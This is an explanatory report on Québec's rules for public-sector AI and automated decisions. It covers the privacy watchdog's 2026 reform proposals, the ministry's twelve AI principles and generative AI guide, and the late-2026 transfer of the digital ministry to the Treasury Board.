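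The Commission's reason is that the existing laws aren't explicit enough and provide no framework for inferred information. The wording of the Access Act supports this concern. Section 65 now sets out what a body must tell people when it collects information "from the person concerned", and has a separate rule for information from third parties. A prediction calculated from an existing database fits neither description well. Section 84, on the right to obtain one's data in a reusable format, contrasts information collected from a person with information created or inferred about them. A public body could use these provisions to argue that it doesn't have to tell people about its predictions, despite the 2022 decision.

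Another recommendation would require a parent's or guardian's consent for algorithmic inferences about a child under 14, unless the inference is clearly for the child's benefit. Sixth-grade pupils are usually 11 or 12, so this would apply to a tool like the one at Val-des-Cerfs. A school would almost certainly rely on the exception, since it could say it was trying to keep the child in school. Parents might reply that a high-risk label can lower teachers' expectations, and the recommendation doesn't settle who is right.

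The most direct proposal on automated decisions would make the algorithmic impact assessment compulsory, alongside the privacy impact assessment, whenever an AI system is intended to make such decisions about people. The privacy assessment would also have to consider people's other rights and freedoms, which could include discrimination. Because the algorithmic assessment would be compulsory only for AI, the proposal might not cover the simple income check in Léa's case, although section 65.2 does. It is also unclear whether the proposal would cover a tool whose results an official approves.

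The Commission proposes making it a specific contravention to fail to carry out a required privacy assessment, and publishing summaries of assessments in certain public-sector cases. These changes are meant to make assessments easier to enforce and more visible. In some circumstances, a public body would have to consult a committee representing the people affected. The Commission would also narrow the situations that require an assessment and let the government exempt some of them by regulation. This trade-off is sensible if it moves effort from routine projects to risky ones, but a badly drafted exemption could remove the only check on a system before it goes into use.

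In its first chapter, on access to documents, the Commission also recommends a central register of public-sector algorithms. A law or regulation would specify the information public bodies must publish about each AI system they use or plan to use. The Commission calls the government's existing publication efforts promising, but wants publication to be a legal obligation. This obligation could be added to the regulation on the publication of documents, which currently covers only 7% of the bodies subject to the Access Act. In that case, the register would miss most bodies unless the government also accepted the Commission's proposal to extend the regulation to all of them. With a complete register, people in Léa's position could look up whether a programme used software even if they never received a notice.

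These proposals reflect the Commission's wider argument that Québec's privacy laws still treat the use of personal information like a contract, in which people knowingly supply information and then control it through consent and individual rights. This works poorly when organisations observe or infer much of what they know. The Commission also thinks that procedural duties can let a risky practice continue as long as the organisation completes the right steps. Much the same criticism applies to section 65.2, since a body can comply by sending a notice and hearing the person out, however poor the system is. The Commission recommends a public debate on adding to the existing laws, for example with outright bans on some practices and controls on technologies before organisations use them. It acknowledges that it is too early to measure all of Law 25's effects.

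Jean-François Roberge, then the minister responsible for access and privacy, tabled the report on 11 June 2026. The Commission d'accès à l'information explained that day that a parliamentary committee is supposed to study it and hear from interested people and organisations. But the election was due on 5 October, and Farmilo (2026), in *Quebec's access and privacy watchdog seeks a sweeping overhaul*, expected the study and any legislation to wait for the next government. The outgoing government doesn't appear to have responded to the AI recommendations before the vote.

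Farmilo thought the report's proposals would probably not be adopted, because the Commission had asked for a substantial rewrite of the access law in 2016 and was still waiting for it ten years later. That delay is a better predictor for the proposals on access to documents than for those on privacy, because the legislature did overhaul the privacy rules in 2021. Section 65.2 was part of that overhaul.

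## The ministry's AI rules and its transfer to the Treasury Board

The ministry's AI principles cover the many government tools that guide employees instead of deciding cases, which section 65.2 does not, but the principles have less legal force. On 27 June 2024, Éric Caire, then the minister, adopted a Statement of Principles for the responsible use of AI by public bodies through *Arrêté numéro 2024-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2024), published in the Gazette officielle du Québec. On 3 December 2025, his successor, Gilles Bélanger, replaced the ten-principle text with a twelve-principle version through *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2025), also published in the Gazette.

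### What counts as AI

The statement uses the OECD's definition of AI. The OECD defines an AI system as an automated system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. The statement also adopts any later change the OECD makes to this definition, so its scope can change without a new ministerial order.

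Under this definition, a program that only compares a family's income with a limit probably isn't AI, because a person wrote the rule and the program infers nothing. A model that uses past files to estimate which applications contain errors is AI.

The principles apply to the public bodies listed in the Information Resources Act, at every stage from planning a system to retiring it. These bodies must also make sure that their suppliers follow the principles. The effort put into applying the principles should be proportionate to the system's risks and expected benefits.

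### The twelve principles

| Principle | What public bodies should do | Main change in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respect for people and the rule of law | Respect rights and use lawfully collected data | Suggests a structured risk-management process |
| Inclusion and equity | Meet the population's needs and avoid a digital divide | None |
| Reliability and robustness | Check that systems work consistently, with accurate data free of harmful bias | Suggests regular data checks and tests before deployment |
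| Security | Meet information-security obligations | Refers to minimum measures set by the chief information officer |
| Efficiency, effectiveness and relevance | Improve services and manage resources well | Encourages specialised systems where a task needs high precision |
| Sustainability | Use AI in keeping with sustainable development | None |
| Transparency | Tell citizens and businesses that they use AI | No longer mentions the system's nature and scope |
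| Explainability | Clearly explain decisions, predictions and actions that concern people | Recommends open models as an aid |
| Responsibility | Set up governance and controls | Makes bodies entirely responsible, even for autonomous systems |
| Competence | Train staff | None |
| Autonomy and human supervision | Keep people active in supervision and decisions | New |
| Digital sovereignty | Reduce dependence on foreign suppliers | New |

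The 2024 text mentioned human supervision only as part of the responsibility principle. The new principle on human supervision is aimed particularly at agentic AI, systems that can carry out a series of actions on their own. A public body must have ways to validate the system's actions, intervene in them or stop them. Together with the stronger wording on responsibility, this makes it harder for a ministry to blame its software for a bad decision.

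The rules on digital sovereignty are less strict. Public bodies should favour Québec or other Canadian suppliers that host their systems in Québec, but only "when possible". They should also prioritize state-controlled data centres, particularly for sensitive data, or justify not using them. A ministry could still buy an American AI model if it gave a good reason.

The revision weakened the transparency principle. In 2024, public bodies were supposed to tell people when they were using an AI system and what its nature and scope were. Now they only have to tell people that they use it. A small AI symbol on a web page might be enough, since the statement suggests a visual marker as evidence of compliance. An applicant couldn't tell from the symbol whether the system had answered a question about opening hours or assessed her file.

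Other suggested evidence is also undemanding. For example, a public body can cite staff training to show competence, but attending a course doesn't show that employees can spot a wrong answer.

### A guideline without a right of complaint

Legally, the statement is a guideline (*orientation*). Section 21 of the Information Resources Act lets the minister set guidelines on the principles or practices that public bodies should apply when managing information resources. The 2024 order states that compliance can be checked under section 22.2 of the Act. The 2025 order replaced only the annex containing the principles, so the rest of the 2024 order is still in force.

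Section 22.4 appears to allow the government to withhold funds from a body after such a check, though neither order mentions this. Losing funds would be a serious threat to a school service centre or a hospital. It would also hurt pupils or patients, so the government would probably hesitate to withhold them.

Neither version gives citizens a right to complain. The explainability principle provides for a clear explanation but doesn't specify whom citizens should ask, how soon the body must answer or what they can do if it refuses. They could still complain to the Commission if the body had also broken the Access Act. If it had breached only the statement, they would have to rely on the ministry choosing to act.

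Léa's hypothetical student aid application shows how the statement differs from section 65.2. If software ranks the files and an official refuses her application, section 65.2 gives her no rights. Under the statement, the ministry should tell her that it uses AI and explain any prediction about her, but she has no clear way to enforce this. If a simple program instead compares her parents' income with the limit and refuses her, section 65.2 gives her enforceable rights, but the statement probably doesn't apply.

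The two rules also cover different bodies. A city that refuses permits by automated processing alone must follow section 65.2, but it does not have to follow the statement, because the Information Resources Act excludes municipalities.

### The rules on generative AI

The ministry set more detailed rules for generative AI, which produces text, sound, images or video. Its *Guide d'application des mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) explains how public bodies should apply a separate set of measures, numbered IA-RI-2025-003-OP. The "IA" probably stands for *indication d'application*, a type of instruction from the chief information officer to public bodies. If so, the measures are likely binding. The guide mixes obligations with recommendations.

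It doesn't cover predictive or recommendation systems, so it wouldn't apply to the dropout tool at Val-des-Cerfs or to a tool that selects tax files for inspection, unless those tools also used generative AI.

The guide is strictest about public systems, which it defines as consumer versions available on the web, free or paid, such as those of ChatGPT and Copilot. A public body can ban them completely. If it allows them, it must adopt internal rules on which systems employees may use and for what.

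Acceptable uses include:

- drafting text that contains nothing sensitive
- rewording, translating or correcting public or unclassified text
- getting help with programming, using anonymised code
- automating tasks in tools the body has approved
- producing public documents

The guide prohibits employees from giving a public system confidential information or using it to process sensitive or strategic data. It also prohibits automated decisions without human supervision and retraining a model on unvalidated outputs.

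Public bodies may process only the personal information they need for a particular use, and must obtain consent where the law requires it. The Access Act generally treats personal information as confidential, so the ban on putting confidential information into public systems should cover it too.

For other systems, the rules depend on how the body has classified the data. It can use unclassified data in any system. It can use restricted or confidential data only in a closed system, which has contractual and technical safeguards against exposing the data. It can use secret and top secret data only in a closed system that is the government's own.

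Suppose an employee in a benefits office wants help with a letter. If her employer allows it, she can paste the programme's public description into ChatGPT and ask for a shorter version, but she can't paste in an applicant's file, even to correct the grammar of a refusal. She might be able to do that in a closed system once her employer has assessed and approved the use.

**Required assessments.** A body must manage the risks of every generative AI system, even one that uses no personal information. This goes further than the Access Act, which requires a privacy impact assessment only when a project involves personal information. The ministry proposes six steps:

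1. Assess how ready the organisation is to use AI.
2. Document the need, the intended use and the data involved.
3. Rank possible uses, taking legal, security and ethical risks into account.
4. Analyse each category of risk in depth and plan ways to reduce it.
5. Have a designated authority decide whether to approve the system.
6. Monitor and review the risks for as long as the system is in use.

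The body must also obtain a security opinion and train staff before giving them access. The guide recommends the ministry's own tools for analysing product and privacy risks. It doesn't require bodies to publish the results, so outsiders would struggle to tell a careful assessment from a superficial one.

One table in the guide makes an emergency stop and human validation before critical actions compulsory, but a later section only recommends them. A body that wanted to do the minimum could rely on the later section. The human supervision principle supports the stricter reading, since bodies are expected to have some means of validating, correcting or stopping a system.

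### Use and compliance

There seem to be no published figures on how many public bodies follow the principles or the generative AI measures. The best available number is the count of 258 algorithms in the government's inventory, which measures reported use rather than compliance. A count of the checks done under section 22.2, with their results, would be more useful.

By late July 2026, the government had set aside some AI and automation projects in the public service, according to a headline in L'Écho de Laval. This alone is weak evidence that the rules are working, because governments also drop projects to save money or because the technology performs worse than expected.

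### SAAQclic and the 2026 election

The cost of government technology became a political issue well before the election. The best-known case was SAAQclic, the online platform of the public corporation that issues driver's licences and registers vehicles. Its launch in February 2023 caused long queues at service centres. Two years later, Québec's auditor general estimated that the wider project would cost at least $1.1 billion, about $500 million more than planned. Caire resigned as minister on 27 February 2025, and Premier François Legault appointed Bélanger the next day, according to CNW's *Ajustement au Conseil des ministres* (2025).

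On 14 September 2026, during the election campaign, the Parti Québécois (2026) criticised another overrun, on the SIFA project, which the public broadcaster Radio-Canada had revealed. According to Paradis (2026) in *Explosion des coûts*, the party promised to audit every provincial IT project then under way.

The election took place on 5 October. On 21 October the new premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, appointed Anne Nguyen, a newly elected member of the National Assembly, as minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs. He had praised her AI expertise during the campaign, according to CIME's *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026). She is also responsible for the Laurentides region.

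News broke on 2 November that the government was dismantling the ministry and placing all its staff under Alain Therrien, the president of the Treasury Board. *Démantèlement du ministère en Cybersécurité* (Dupont, 2026) credited Radio-Canada with the report. Therrien's office told Radio-Canada that the changes, which affected more than 2,000 employees, were already in force but would need a change in the law. Nguyen, whose ministerial title mentions AI, works under Therrien and so doesn't have a separate department.

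### The arguments over the transfer

Therrien reportedly cites section 9 of the Executive Power Act as the legal authority for the transfer and the need to reform IT contracts as the reason for it. That reason is somewhat persuasive, because the Treasury Board controls spending and so is well placed to question a project before its costs grow. It can also compare the prices different bodies pay. But it could probably do much of this without absorbing the ministry's cybersecurity staff.

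The corporation signed the main SAAQclic contract in 2017, when the Treasury Board was responsible for information resources across government, and the platform opened in 2023 under the ministry. Because neither arrangement prevented the overrun, the case doesn't show whether the Board would do better than the ministry.

Bélanger and former managers of the ministry have denounced the decision. Bélanger believes the government will use it to cut jobs, 95.7 KYK reported. He has an obvious interest in defending his old department, but mergers often create duplicate positions in management and administration, and experienced security staff could leave if they expect cuts.

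Steve Waterhouse, a cybersecurity expert, thinks Québec is back where it started. He is partly right, since the chief information officer's team worked at the Treasury Board before 2022. But Therrien is now also responsible for the work of Infrastructures technologiques Québec, which was then a separate agency, so the Board has more direct control than it had before the ministry existed.

Québec solidaire, a left-wing party, has reportedly objected as well. Between them, the critics worry about expertise, security and accountability. During the campaign, the Parti Québécois proposed a new agency, Cyberdéfense Québec, to protect critical infrastructure. Hackfest Communication noted that the party gave no budget or timetable and didn't explain what the agency would add to the ministry and the existing Québec cybersecurity centre. If the government creates the agency, some security staff may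 have to move a second time.

The accountability concern has a concrete basis in the ministry's finances. Therrien now oversees the staff who provide technology services to other bodies and chairs the committee that approves the prices of those services. A hospital that thinks it is paying too much would be appealing to him whether it went to the ministry or the committee.

### The chief information officer

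The transfer also raises a legal problem that moving staff doesn't solve. The ministry's deputy minister is by law the chief information officer, who authorises data mobility under Law 95, and the position has reportedly been vacant since the reorganisation.

On 21 October, the day it appointed Nguyen, the cabinet also moved Nicolas Paradis, the deputy minister of municipal affairs, to the premier's department. He took charge of senior posts, government efficiency and regulatory relief there, according to the Secrétariat aux emplois supérieurs' *Nominations du 21 octobre 2026 du Conseil des ministres* (2026). It is unclear whether the government has since named a new chief information officer, issued a formal transfer order or introduced the bill it needs. It is also unclear what came of a review of the Information Resources Act due by 13 June 2026.

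The AI rules depend on the same official. The directorate that drafted the principles worked in the branch for the chief information officer and governance, according to the ministry's *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The principles probably remain in force under Therrien, because moving staff doesn't repeal a ministerial order. But someone has to update the minimum security measures for AI tools and maintain the risk-assessment tools and training courses that the generative AI guide relies on.

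A vacancy could stop all new data transfers, because an official source that had completed every other step might have nobody with the power to authorise the transfer. Authorisations already given would probably stay in force, since a decision doesn't normally lapse when the official who made it leaves.

The government's simplest solution would be to appoint an acting deputy minister until the law changes. It might instead argue that section 9 allows Therrien to assign the work to a Treasury Board official. But even if that section lets the cabinet reassign a minister's duties, it may not cover a power that another statute gives to a particular deputy minister. Someone whose personal information was transferred on the Treasury Board official's authority could then argue that the transfer was unlawful.
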